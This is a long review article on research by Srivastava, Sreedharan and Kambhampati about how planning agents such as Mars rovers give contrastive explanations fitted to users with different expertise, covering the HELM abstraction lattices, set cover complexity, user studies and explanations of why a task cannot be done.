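# Srivastava, Sreedharan and Kambhampati on Explaining an AI Agent's Behavior to Users with Different Expertise

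## How can an agent tell what a user does not know?

Explainable planning is a field of AI research on how machines that choose their own sequences of actions can justify those choices to people. Much of the work uses the example of a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample at a nearby waypoint but proposes to drive back to its lander first. The operator at mission control sees a direct route and asks why the rover does not take it. The reason involves battery charge, which the operator may never have had to think about. An engineer who worked on the power system could object to the same detour and need a quite different answer. The rover has no record of what either person knows, so it has to infer this from the question each one asks.

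Siddharth Srivastava, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati have published on this problem since 2018, when all three were at Arizona State University. Srivastava is a professor there and directs its Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots Lab. He told the student newspaper, The State Press, in *ASU's AAIR Lab increases autonomous robot reasoning* (2026) that more productive use of AI depends on users being able to "identify what their AI systems can safely do". Kambhampati is a professor of computer science and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, according to his Arizona State staff profile, *Subbarao Kambhampati*. Sreedharan took his doctorate at Arizona State and is now an assistant professor at Colorado State University.

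A US National Science Foundation grant to Srivastava and Kambhampati paid for part of the work. NSF wrote that today's robots need highly trained experts to configure and repair them, and that the researchers wanted robots to use a listener's questions as evidence of expertise and fit their explanations to the listener. In *EAGER*, a poster about the grant, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) noted that roughly 10 percent of the US workforce has a bachelor's degree in any branch of science or engineering, and they aimed their work at the other 90 percent.

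### Plans, foils and the user's model

A planning model formally describes a task using fluents, actions, a starting state and a goal. Fluents are facts that actions can make true or false, such as "the battery is above 75 percent". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it works if the actions can all run in order and the last state contains the goal.

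Researchers call the operator's direct route a foil, meaning the alternative plan that the user expected. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why P and not Q?", where P is the agent's plan and Q is the foil. Many psychologists and philosophers hold that people want explanations of this kind. Most earlier planning research had dealt with "why P?", but Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, concentrate on "why not Q?". This makes the agent's task smaller, since it has to rule out only the alternatives that the user has raised.

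Their work grew out of model reconciliation, a method Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had introduced the year before in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). That paper objected that explanations of plans were usually given in terms of the planner's own model, which it called a soliloquy, useful to hardly anyone but an expert debugger. In model reconciliation, an explanation is a change to the user's model of the task, and the agent looks for a small change that makes its plan the best one in the user's model as well. The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. A user who does not know this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off. One correction, that driving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in the user's model.

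To find that correction, the robot has to compare its own model with the user's. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the user's model was available, in the same planning language as the robot's. They acknowledged that in practice the robot would have to learn the user's model, which might differ from its own in level of detail.

*Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations*, a 2018 conference paper by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, drops the assumption that the agent knows the user's model. Its method, HELM, is for an agent that has reason to think the user's model is coarser than its own. HELM still assumes that the user's model is a simplified version of the agent's, with some of the facts left out.

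### Deleting a fluent

In the 2021 article, an abstraction is the planning model that remains after someone deletes a few fluents from the starting state, the goal, and every precondition and effect. For example, deleting the fluent for 75 percent charge changes the rover's sampling action. The 2018 version also made an action's effects uncertain when one of its preconditions was deleted.

| Sampling the rock | Full model | Battery fluent deleted |
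|---|---|---|
| Must hold beforehand | rover is at the rock; it has a store; the store is empty; battery above 75 percent | rover is at the rock; it has a store; the store is empty |
| Becomes true | rover has a rock sample; store is full | rover has a rock sample; store is full |
| Becomes false | store is empty; battery above 75 percent | store is empty |

Any plan that works in the full model still works after the deletion. If an action can run in a state, all its preconditions hold there. After the same fluents are deleted from the preconditions and the state, the remaining preconditions still hold, so the action can still run. Its effects lose the same fluents, so it leads to the original resulting state without them. The same argument applies to each later action, up to the goal, which the deletion cannot make harder to satisfy.

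A plan that works in an abstract model can fail in the full model. For example, the rover starts with its battery below the threshold. In the full model, a plan that drives straight to the rock fails because the battery is too low for sampling. In the model without the battery fluent, the same plan succeeds. A user with an abstract model can therefore accept a plan that will fail, but will never reject one that would work.

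Concretization means putting a deleted fluent back. In practice, the agent tells the user whether the fluent holds at the start, which actions need it, and which actions make it true or false.

### The lattice of possible users

The agent does not know which fluents its user is missing, so it considers many combinations from a list of candidates supplied by the designer. The rover has five candidates: three battery thresholds (25, 50 and 75 percent), whether the store is full, and whether the solar panels are active. Deleting different combinations of these fluents produces a lattice of models, with the full model at the bottom and the simplest at the top. Each step up deletes one fluent, and each step down restores one. A complete lattice for five candidates has 32 models, one for each combination. The paper's rover lattice is smaller and has more than one model at the top.

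So the designer's list gives HELM some initial knowledge of its users. The 2021 article lets designers add more. In one example, a robot puts away groceries. Anybody can easily understand the rule that medicines go in the medicine cabinet, but understanding the limits on how the arm can grasp a jar takes some knowledge of robotics. The designer can arrange the lattice so that the agent tries the household rules first and brings in grasping only if those rules don't answer the question.

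Once the user has proposed a foil, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It keeps the models in which the foil works. The user believes in the foil, so the user's own model must be one of them. In the authors' lattice the operator's direct route leaves seven.
2. Of these it takes the most abstract, which in this case are two. It can find them without testing the whole lattice, because a foil that works in one model also works in every model above it. Checking the top is enough.
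3. It looks for fluents that make the foil fail in all of those most abstract models once they are back in. The authors call these explanatory fluents. Some such set always exists, since restoring every candidate gives the full model, where the foil fails. There may be several, and then the agent wants the cheapest to communicate.

The agent still does not know which model is the user's, but it does not need to. Suppose the foil fails in a very abstract model once the charge fluent is added. The user knows everything in that abstract model and perhaps more, so after the charge fluent is added to both models, the abstract one is still a simplification of the user's. Deleting fluents from a model never breaks a plan that works in it, so a foil that fails in the simplified model must also fail in the user's updated model.

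As long as the assumption about users holds, any fluent that makes the foil fail when restored to the abstract model is new to the user. If the user had known about that fluent, the foil would already have failed in the user's model, and the user would not have asked about it.

### Two users, two answers

The rover plans to drive to the lander, reset there to recharge its battery, drive to the rock, and take the sample. The operator, a novice, proposes driving straight to the rock and taking the sample. The rover responds by explaining the fluent for a 75 percent charge. Sampling needs that much charge, which the rover lacks now but would get by resetting at the lander. Given these facts, the operator's plan fails at its second step, while the rover's plan works. The explanation leaves out the other battery thresholds and the state of the store.

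The engineer's foil is to drive to the rock, recharge from the solar cells, and then sample. Telling the engineer about the 75 percent rule would achieve nothing, since the foil already includes recharging. The foil fails because of the fluent for the solar panels. Charging from the cells requires the panels to be active, and on this rover they are not.

The agent can use a foil to identify something the user is missing, but it can infer little about what else the user knows. The engineer's foil also works in models with no battery fluents, and the agent reasons from the most abstract models it cannot rule out. The rover therefore does not recognise the user as an engineer, and it would give the same reply to a novice who suggested solar charging.

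This tailoring is narrower than the kind in the 2021 article's opening example. There, a rover returns to base before observing a sandstorm and can give either of two true reasons: it must drop off its samples, or its motors are due for recalibration. An operator would probably prefer to hear about the samples and an engineer about the motors. If both reasons defeat the same foil, the rover cannot tell from the foil which person is asking. The designer has to supply that preference through the lattice or the costs of communicating different facts.

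### Users who are mistaken

The assumption that a user may be ignorant but is never wrong does not hold even in the Fetch example. The user there knows that an action tucks the robot's arm, but not that the arm must be tucked before the robot can drive. Deleting a fluent removes it from every action at once, so deletion cannot represent a user who knows only some of a fluent's uses. It also cannot represent this user's mistaken belief that tucking the arm leaves the torso where it was. People who know a machine slightly probably often have similar gaps and mistaken beliefs.

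*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a monograph on the field, describes a harder case, in which a commander follows a search robot through a damaged building using a map from before the disaster. The commander thinks a blocked passage is clear and a clear one is blocked by fire. Deleting preconditions can account for the first mistake but not the second, because it only removes obstacles.

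Sreedharan and colleagues set aside users with false beliefs in 2018, then extended the method to cover them in their 2021 article. Because these users' foils may rest on false beliefs, the agent can no longer use a foil to locate the user in the lattice, and it doesn't try to. Instead, it treats every fluent in its own model as a candidate for explanation. The top of the resulting lattice is a single model with no fluents, in which any plan works. The agent searches from there for explanatory fluents as before and tells the user everything its model contains about them.

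After the explanation, the user is right about the fluents it covers, even if they are wrong about the rest. Deleting the rest from the user's corrected model leaves exactly the model in which the agent has already shown that the foil fails. Deleting fluents cannot make a working plan fail, so the foil must also fail in the user's corrected model. The proof assumes that the user accepts the explanation and that the user's model contains no fluents missing from the agent's. It therefore does not cover an operator who believes that the rover must stay out of the shade when the rover's model has no fluent for shade.

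Sreedharan and colleagues concede that these explanations can be "much larger" than those of ordinary model reconciliation, because they list every use of a fluent in the agent's model, including uses the user already knows. An operator who understands the battery rules but has misread the current charge would have to go through all the rules again. Ordinary model reconciliation would correct only the false belief, but it needs the user's model to do so.

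The extension also addresses only half of the question. If each passage in the damaged building has its own fluent, the robot can rule out the commander's route by reporting the blockage on it, but the commander will still believe that the robot's route runs through a fire. Srivastava, Sreedharan and Kambhampati treat doubts about the agent's own plan as a separate type of query, for which the agent has to find a level of detail at which the doubtful step makes sense. They ran no separate experiments on mistaken users because, they argue, the computation reduces to the ordinary one. That is a fair reason not to measure running time again, but they would still need to test whether people give up a false belief when a robot contradicts it.

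### What the agent needs in advance

In *PLEASE*, a 2023 paper, Vasileiou and Yeoh object to any assumed model of what the user knows. If the agent includes only what it is sure the user knows, the model will be nearly empty and the explanations needlessly long. If it includes guesses, the explanations may make no sense to the user. They ask instead for only a list of task-related terms that the user recognises, plus a partial user model if one is available. In a delivery task, the list might include trucks and locations but not aeroplanes.

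Their method also works in the opposite direction from HELM. It starts with a complete explanation and removes unfamiliar terms until the explanation is short enough, using an operation from logic called forgetting. Suppose the rover's explanation contains the facts that it carries battery pack 00920 and that any rover with this pack is below 75 percent. To forget the pack, the method first draws the conclusions that depend on it and then discards every statement that mentions it, leaving the fact that the rover is below 75 percent. HELM's deletion would remove a fluent and every condition that mentions it, whereas forgetting keeps any conclusions that can be stated in the remaining vocabulary.

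The complaint applies more to the 2017 method than to HELM, which does not rely on a single guess about the user. But Vasileiou and Yeoh are right that a person can know a word without knowing how it matters to the task. Most operators have heard of batteries but don't know the 75 percent rule. Vasileiou and Yeoh's framework can represent such a person, unlike HELM's basic lattice, but it requires the user to supply a vocabulary, while HELM needs only the foil.

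Sreedharan and Kambhampati, who also worked on HELM, raise a different objection with Soni in *Not all users are the same* (2021). They point out that the earlier methods allow for uncertainty about the user's model but need someone to write out the possible models in an explicit, declarative form. Where nobody can do that, they propose learning from data. Observers watch a robot, receive various explanatory messages, and mark which of the robot's steps make sense to them. The system groups observers who need similar messages into user types. During a conversation, it updates its estimate of the user's type from the steps that the user finds odd. This works for false beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge. For example, one type in their rescue scenario thinks that refuelling is pointless and that puddles can break the robot.

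Srivastava, Sreedharan and Kambhampati tested their method on 40 people. Half received explanations fitted to their estimated type, and the other half received explanations broad enough to satisfy every type. The first group finished in 101 seconds on average, compared with 120 for the second, and still found 0.65 steps puzzling, compared with 1.45. It also scored 3.45 out of 4 on a quiz about the robot, compared with 2.6. All three differences were statistically significant. However, real users may not fall into groups as neatly as these participants did. The experimenters had assigned each participant a type and taught them its beliefs just beforehand, and the system had learned the types from simulated observers.

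## What is the shortest explanation that answers the user, and does it help?

Several different facts can defeat the same foil, and HELM looks for the shortest explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues measure length by counting the changes an explanation makes to the user's model. Telling the operator that sampling needs a 75 percent charge is one change, and adding that a reset at the lander restores the charge is another. Explaining a fluent that appears in every action therefore takes more changes than explaining one that appears in a single action.

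In one of their test problems, the user thinks a rover can transmit information about a sample without collecting one. Explaining everything on the designer's list would take 55 changes, but HELM finds an explanation that takes two, both about whether the rover has analysed soil from a given place.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that how hard an explanation is to understand also depends on the user's mental load and familiarity with the concepts, which they leave out for simplicity. The later system by Soni and colleagues, which learns types of user from data, adds a penalty for its messages to a penalty for each step that the user still finds puzzling. Unlike HELM, which has to refute every foil, it can leave a minor puzzle unexplained if explaining it would add a larger penalty.

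### Why the cheapest explanation can be hard to find

A fluent defeats a foil if one of the foil's actions, or the goal, needs the fluent to have a value it does not have at that point. This depends on the fluent's starting value and the actions in the foil, not on which other fluents are in the model. Two fluents together therefore defeat exactly the foils that at least one of them defeats alone.

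The lowest-cost answer to a single foil is therefore always a single fluent. The agent can test each candidate and choose the lowest-cost one that works.

The problem becomes difficult when the user proposes several foils, because one fluent may defeat only some of them. The agent then faces the set cover problem: given a list of items and a collection of weighted sets, find the selection of sets with the lowest total weight that covers every item. Here the items are the foils, and each fluent corresponds to the set of foils it defeats. A set's weight is the effort of explaining its fluent.

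Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Sreedharan and colleagues show that finding the smallest explanation is just as hard by turning any set cover problem into an explanation problem, with one foil for each item and one fluent for each set. A fast method for finding the smallest explanation would then solve set cover quickly too.

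Their exact method searches through combinations of fluents in order of increasing cost and stops at the first that rules out every foil. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each candidate fluent, so twelve candidates give 4,096. A second version uses a rough estimate of the remaining cost to decide which combinations to try first. The estimate can be too high, so this version may miss the lowest-cost explanation.

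### The greedy shortcut

The greedy algorithm builds an explanation one fluent at a time, always adding the fluent with the lowest cost per newly defeated foil. It can ignore foils it has already defeated because restoring more fluents never makes them work again.

Suppose there are four foils and three candidate fluents.

| Fluent | Foils it defeats | Cost | Cost per foil at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
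| A | 1, 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| B | 3, 4 | 3 | 1.50 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1.33 |

The algorithm first takes C, which has the lowest cost per foil. That leaves foil 1, which only A defeats, so it adds A, for a total cost of 7. The lowest-cost explanation is A and B, with a total cost of 6.

Sreedharan and colleagues stated in 2018 and again in 2021 that the greedy algorithm's cost is at most ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is the largest number of foils that any one fluent defeats. This bound cannot be right as written. If no fluent defeats more than one foil, ln *k* is zero, so the explanation would need to have zero cost. In the example, *k* is 3 and ln 3 is about 1.10, which would limit the greedy cost to 6.6, but the actual greedy cost is 7.

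They cite Young's *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* (2008) for the bound, but it gives a larger factor, the harmonic number *H<sub>k</sub>* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. Young notes that this is approximately ln *k*, which probably explains the slip. For the example, *H*<sub>3</sub> is about 1.83, so the limit is 11.

Young's proof divides the greedy algorithm's total cost among the foils. Suppose a fluent in the lowest-cost explanation has cost *w* and defeats *k* foils. When the greedy algorithm defeats the first of these, all *k* are still open, so it could have chosen this fluent at a cost of *w*/*k* per foil. It always chooses the lowest cost per foil, so the first foil's share is at most *w*/*k*. By the same reasoning, the next foil's share is at most *w*/(*k* − 1), and so on up to *w* for the last. These shares add up to at most *w* times *H<sub>k</sub>*. Summing over all the fluents in the lowest-cost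 explanation gives the bound.

The correction does not change the algorithm or the experiments. For a user with four foils, the greedy explanation costs at most about 2.08 times the minimum. Young adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor for set cover in general, under assumptions most complexity theorists accept.

Sreedharan and colleagues also handle foils that would succeed but cost more than the agent's plan, such as a plan to lift a heavy block that the user believes is light. The agent restores fluents until the foil fails or costs more than its own plan. In this setting, restoring two fluents together may rule out a foil that restoring either one alone would not, so the greedy method and its guarantee no longer apply.

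### How personal is the answer?

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an agent need not give a longer explanation when it does not know the user's model. For abstractions made by deleting fluents, the minimal explanation for the most abstract models is also minimal for the user's real model, whichever it is.

This is because each fluent defeats foils independently of the others, so anyone who sincerely proposes a given foil must be missing every fluent that could defeat it. These people may differ in what else they know, but the same shortest explanation would answer all of them.

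Together, the propositions also imply that HELM does not measure expertise. In a complete lattice, any foil that works in the user's model also works in the single model at the top, so the search starts there for every user. Two people who propose the same foils therefore get the same explanation, whatever their expertise.

Sreedharan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They describe their explanations as tailored to the user's background, partly because the method tries to locate the user's model in the lattice. But under their own assumptions, locating it more exactly would not shorten the answer. Tailoring the answer to the question is still useful, since what people ask often reflects what they know.

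Any further tailoring comes from the designer. For example, to make the grocery robot mention household rules before grasping, the designer builds a lattice without the models that include grasping but not the rules. The algorithm fills in the missing models so that its usual search works, then adds a penalty to the cost of each fluent. The penalty grows with the cost of everything the user would have to learn to reach that fluent in the designer's original lattice. It reflects the designer's expectations about users in general, and the robot does not adjust it after meeting a particular user.

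### How fast the search runs

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the three search methods on five standard domains from the International Planning Competition, with 30 problems in each. For each problem, they randomly chose half of the domain's predicates as candidates for deletion. A predicate is a template for fluents, such as "the rover has a soil analysis from waypoint *w*". To produce the foils, they picked simplified models at random and found plans that worked in those models but failed in the full model. The table gives average results for four foils.

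| Domain | Cost of explaining every candidate | Cheapest cost | Greedy cost | Exact search (seconds) | Greedy search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.70 | 17.19 | 18.45 | 24.99 | 10.34 |
| Rover | 192.83 | 10.87 | 11.42 | 203.83 | 49.32 |
| Satellite | 62.73 | 43.27 | 43.88 | 18.67 | 5.85 |
| Woodworking | 154.00 | 28.62 | 30.41 | 24.70 | 12.13 |
| Sokoban | 220.69 | 136.41 | 141.93 | 8.75 | 5.23 |

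On Satellite, greedy search cut the time by about 68 percent and raised the cost by 1.4 percent. The largest cost increase was about 7 percent, on Barman, far below the theoretical limit.

With a single foil, greedy search was slower than exact search on three of the five domains. On Rover it took 19.18 seconds, against 7.86 for exact search. The greedy algorithm first works out which foils every candidate defeats, which takes time when plans are long. This step is worthwhile only when the explanation needs several predicates. The version of the search guided by an estimate was a little faster than exact search throughout, and the cost of its explanations was practically the same.

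On Rover, the shortest explanation needed about 6 percent of the changes that a full explanation would have needed. It needed 62 percent on Sokoban and 69 percent on Satellite, so even the shortest explanation can be long. The foils came from the same lattices that the algorithms searched, which guaranteed that the simulated users had gaps in their knowledge but no false beliefs. The tests therefore measured computing time and explanation length, but did not measure whether people find the explanations useful.

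### The Sokoban experiment

For their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 Arizona State students to test whether people find a more abstract model easier to work with. The students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked places. In this version the player first had to turn on a switch. The students knew which actions were available but not what the actions did or required, and they had five minutes to finish.

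Whenever a student tried an impossible move, the program explained why it had failed. For 14 students, the explanation showed the full state of the game, every precondition of the move, and the complete model. The other 14 saw the same kinds of information with most fluents deleted. If they kept making mistakes, the program kept the fluents from earlier explanations and added new ones.

The students with abstract explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the others. They also reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that combines six scales using weights each person chooses.

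| Measure (lower is better) | Abstract explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 163.5 | 200.9 |
| Total workload | 8.43 | 10.15 |
| Mental demand | 1.41 | 2.90 |
| Effort | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Frustration | 2.19 | 2.50 |
| Time pressure | 1.72 | 1.93 |
| Performance | 1.71 | 1.19 |
| Physical demand | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Mental demand accounts for most of the difference in workload, as the researchers had predicted. The group with abstract explanations scored worse on physical demand, which hardly matters in a keyboard game, and on performance, which measures how successful people felt. They may have felt less successful despite finishing sooner, or given performance more weight.

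Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant, but they report no statistical test and no measure of how much individuals varied. With 14 people in each group, a few quick or slow players could account for much of a 37-second gap.

The experiment also left out HELM's search. To keep response times equal, the program picked one of the failed preconditions at random and built the abstract explanation around it. The students were not asking why an agent had chosen its plan, and the researchers did not compare novices with experts. The result supports the modest claim that people learning a task do better with a few relevant facts than with the whole model. It does not show that the facts HELM's search would choose are the best to give, or that different users need different facts.

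### Evidence from other settings

A more recent experiment suggests that deleting details may help people answer faster but not more accurately. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from explained examples, then tested them on new ones without explanations. Some participants saw full explanations. For others, the researchers deleted details that made no difference to the answer, merged details that had the same effect (such as "water or mud" for a plant's habitat), or did both. Deleting details made people significantly faster, while merging them made people significantly more accurate. Classifying plants is simpler than following a plan, but the result is relevant to HELM, which only deletes details. Its explanations might save users effort without helping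 them understand the task better.

*JEDAI* (Shah, Angle and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Srivastava's group that uses HELM and teaches beginners to program robots. The user assembles a plan from blocks on a screen, and if some steps cannot work, HELM explains one of the errors. A cost function determines which one, and designers can adjust it for users with different backgrounds. *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots* (Karia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compared this system with a successor, JEDAI.Ed, in a study of 42 students from outside computer science. The students rated the successor's explanations 3.38 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.42 for the original's, and solved the test task 20 percent faster with the successor. Both systems use HELM, so the study does not isolate HELM's contribution. The successor also had a better interface,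 explanations worded by a language model, and practice problems that adapted to the student. When 19 more students used it without the adaptive problems, the gain in speed largely disappeared.

### How people explain plans themselves

If people naturally explain plans by picking out a few features of a task, that would be a reason for machines to do the same. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four planning tasks, with two questions about each. Every question added a restriction that made the best plan worse or left no plan at all, and the participants had to explain why. When asked why a delivery takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck, many mentioned that the meat spoils after 21 minutes. If the spoiling rule is deleted from the planning model, the unrefrigerated truck is just as fast, so the rule counts as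 a cause of the delay.

Two researchers matched the reasons people gave in the 160 answers to features that could be deleted in this way. They found at least one match in 151 answers, or 94 percent, and 265 matches in all. In 60 percent of the matches, deleting the feature removed the whole difference between the plans. In another 18 percent, deleting it made no difference. In a satellite task, for instance, people blamed the delay on having to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while it was busy with something else.

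The 94 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers counted a match even when someone only described how the plans differed, such as by saying that one route involved an extra drive. Almost any sensible answer mentions a condition or a duration, and both can be deleted from a model. The statistical tests also treated the answers as independent, although each person gave eight. Krarup and colleagues present the study as exploratory and leave confirming their hypotheses to later work.

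The researchers had also expected people to give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 answers did, which does not support the hypothesis (p = 0.26). The other 80 gave between two and five. HELM, by contrast, always answers a single foil with one fluent if it finds the optimal explanation. People seem willing to say more than the minimum, though the comparison is loose. The participants were explaining why one plan was worse than another, which can have several causes, and 101 of the 265 matches concerned how long actions take.

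Krarup and colleagues nevertheless recommend that automatic explanations be minimal. In a companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), they use patterns from the participants' answers to narrow and guide a computer's search for explanations.

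## How can an agent explain that a task cannot be done?

In the cases so far, the agent had a working plan and could compare it with the user's, but sometimes no plan works. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, give the example of a woman who orders one taxi for herself and three friends. The booking system replies that this is impossible and offers two taxis. She wants to know why one won't do, but the system has no successful one-taxi trip to show her. She also hasn't described a plan of her own that it could refute, and refuting one plan would not rule out the others.

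Existing methods could prove that a task is impossible, but researchers designed the proofs for other programs to check. This work continues with *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), which presents a formally verified checker for tasks with timed actions. A proof can assure the passenger that the system made no mistake without telling her anything about taxis. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes such proofs as insufficient for people to understand why a task failed.

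Other methods look for an "excuse", a change that would make the task possible. For example, one taxi would be enough if two of the friends were already at the destination. That is true, but it leaves out the cause, a new city rule limiting taxis to two passengers.

### Finding the step that fails

People tend to break a long task into subgoals, so Sreedharan and colleagues explain a failure by naming a subgoal that the agent needs but cannot reach. They find these subgoals using landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. To pick up four people, a taxi must at some point hold three, so holding three passengers is a landmark, and the new rule makes it impossible.

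An impossible task has no successful plans, so every fact technically meets the definition of a landmark, which is a fact that occurs in every successful plan. The method therefore takes its landmarks from a simplified model in which the task is possible, using the same lattice of abstractions as HELM.

1. The agent finds the simplest model in which the task is still impossible. It starts from the most abstract models, where the task looks possible, and searches for the cheapest explanatory fluents, which here have to make the task impossible in all of them.
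2. It moves one level up the lattice, to a slightly simpler model in which the task is possible again. Standard planning software extracts the landmarks of that model and the order in which plans must reach them.
3. It returns to the impossible model, tests the landmarks in order, and reports the first that it cannot reach. If it can reach all of them, it reports the final goal instead.

The agent tests each landmark together with the ones before it, since it might be able to reach a later landmark only by skipping an earlier one. For each test, it builds a new planning task with extra fluents that record which landmarks it has already achieved. The goal is to achieve the landmark for the first time, after achieving the earlier ones in their proper order. If a planner finds no solution, the agent cannot reach the landmark.

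In the paper's main example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample and return to its starting point. The rock sample is at waypoint 4, but the ground on the way there is too rough for the rover. The operator's map does not show the rough ground. The designer has listed four things the operator may not know: which paths the rover can cross, and whether it has equipment for rock samples, equipment for soil samples, and somewhere to store the samples.

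With all four deleted, the task looks possible. Restoring just the fluents for crossable paths makes it impossible. In the simpler model without them, every plan takes the rover to waypoint 4, so being there is a landmark, but the rover cannot get there once they are restored. The rover therefore tells the operator which paths are crossable and that it can drive only along those, and then that it cannot reach waypoint 4. The second part helps an operator who has all the facts but has not worked out what follows from them.

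### Why the answer holds for an unknown user

A landmark that is unreachable in a simple model is also unreachable in every more detailed one. Deleting fluents never stops a sequence of actions from working, so any way of reaching waypoint 4 in a detailed model would also work in the simple one, where the test found none. The landmark also remains necessary, because every plan that works in the detailed model works in the simple one, where it must pass through the landmark.

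As with HELM, the agent can therefore explain the failure without knowing the user's model, but it may repeat things the user already knows. Suppose that rough ground blocks the short route to a sample and a weak battery rules out the long one. An operator who knows about the ground but not the battery will think the long route is possible. The agent starts from a model with neither fact and has to restore both, so it explains the ground as well. HELM's basic method avoids such repetition because it starts from a specific foil. A user who only thinks that the task can be done has not said how, so the agent gives the same explanation to everyone who asks why it is impossible.

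The landmarks can also be vague, because the model one level up may leave out most of the task. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *D3WA+*, when they built the method into a tool for people who use dialogue planning to design chatbots by describing what the bot can do. They take landmarks from the model in which the task is impossible, after assuming that actions never make a fact false, which often makes the task possible. If the task is still impossible, the fluent restored last is the missing landmark.

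### Turning a request into a constraint

Users often name specific actions instead of just asking "why not?" For example, the operator asks why the rover doesn't collect the rock at waypoint 4 and the soil at waypoint 7. The operator has given only part of a plan, without the driving or the order of the two steps. Sreedharan and colleagues treat this partial plan as a constraint that divides all possible plans into those that include both actions and those that do not.

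They then build the constraint into the planning model. Extra fluents record how much of the request the agent has carried out, the requested actions update them, and the goal requires the whole request to be complete. The plans that work in the new model are exactly the plans that worked before and also satisfy the request. If no such plan exists, the agent can explain why in the usual three steps. It deletes only fluents from the original task, since deleting the ones that track the request might make it answer a different question.

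The same technique covers requests about order, such as clearing one room before moving on to two others. It also applies when the task is possible but the user's request is not. A HELM foil is the special case in which the request allows only one plan. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people would be more comfortable giving a partial request than a complete plan. A request can also shorten the explanation. If the operator above asks about the long route, for example, the agent only has to explain the battery.

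The 2019 method needs someone to write the request in a formal language, and the paper leaves translation from English to later work. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for this translation in a different explanation system. The researchers checked 100 user questions and found that the software had correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. However, the users were asking about a fixed list of goals. The researchers had switched off the component that turns new requests into formal constraints so that all participants would solve the same task.

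### Which explanations people chose

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited about 120 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to read invented dialogues about delivering a package. In one dialogue, Bob proposes a complicated route using several trucks and a train, and Alice asks him to send the package by plane instead. Bob has to explain that this is impossible because no truck has enough fuel to get the package to the airport.

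In the first study, 45 people chose between three explanations that all mentioned the fuel. The first added only the landmark (the package cannot reach the airport). The second also gave an example of a failed plan, including where the truck runs out of fuel. The third instead listed three failed plans. Of the 39 people who passed a control question, 94.8 percent chose one of the first two, which the researchers call concise, and 51.28 percent chose the first. The third explanation was both longer and the only one without the landmark, so this result does not show which difference led people to reject it.

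The second study, with 75 other people, replaced the list with a single failed plan. An explanation that included the landmark was chosen by 75.4 percent, and 44.2 percent wanted the failed plan as well. The paper reports 60 valid answers, but these percentages are consistent with 61.

The 75.4 percent result is weaker evidence for landmarks than it seems. Two of the three options included the landmark, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them about 67 percent of the time. With 61 people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 31 percent chose the landmark alone, compared with 25 percent for the failed plan alone. The preference for concise explanations in the first study is unlikely to be due to chance.

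Both studies measured preference but did not test understanding, since nobody had to predict what the trucks could do or find a delivery that would work. The distinction mattered in a study by Fouilhé and colleagues, which measured both opinions and performance. In it, 131 people planned a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals that could not all fit. When someone's choice was impossible, the system identified the smallest sets of goals that clashed, such as cooking dinner and taking the children to an evening match. About half the participants asked questions through a language model, and the others used a menu with fixed answers. The language model group rated the explanations significantly more helpful, but its average score of 20.8 out of 27 was not significantly different from the menu group's 20.5.

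In a small study for *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019), ten computer science PhD students explained why a task was impossible by marking the parts of a grid that made it so. Most of the simplified grids that the researchers' program produced were similar to the students' answers. But some students marked the obstacles, and others marked the dead ends behind them. The rover's two-part explanation would cover both, since it describes the rough ground and names the place the rover cannot reach.

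### Running time and length

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their method on five problems in each of eight domains, and it solved all 40 within the 100-minute limit. They measured explanation cost much as they had for HELM, by counting changes to the user's model. The table gives averages, and an asterisk marks the domains from a 2016 competition on unsolvable tasks.

| Domain | Time (seconds) | Explanation cost | Cost of the full model |
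|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.1 | 11.6 | 30.2 |
| Satellite | 19.2 | 6 | 43.6 |
| Depots | 20.2 | 13 | 51 |
| Storage | 50.3 | 20 | 55.8 |
| Rover | 263.6 | 7.5 | 15.75 |
| Bottleneck* | 504.4 | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Over-tpp* | 1,065.5 | 842.8 | 881.2 |
| Over-Rover* | 2,047.4 | 29.8 | 92.6 |

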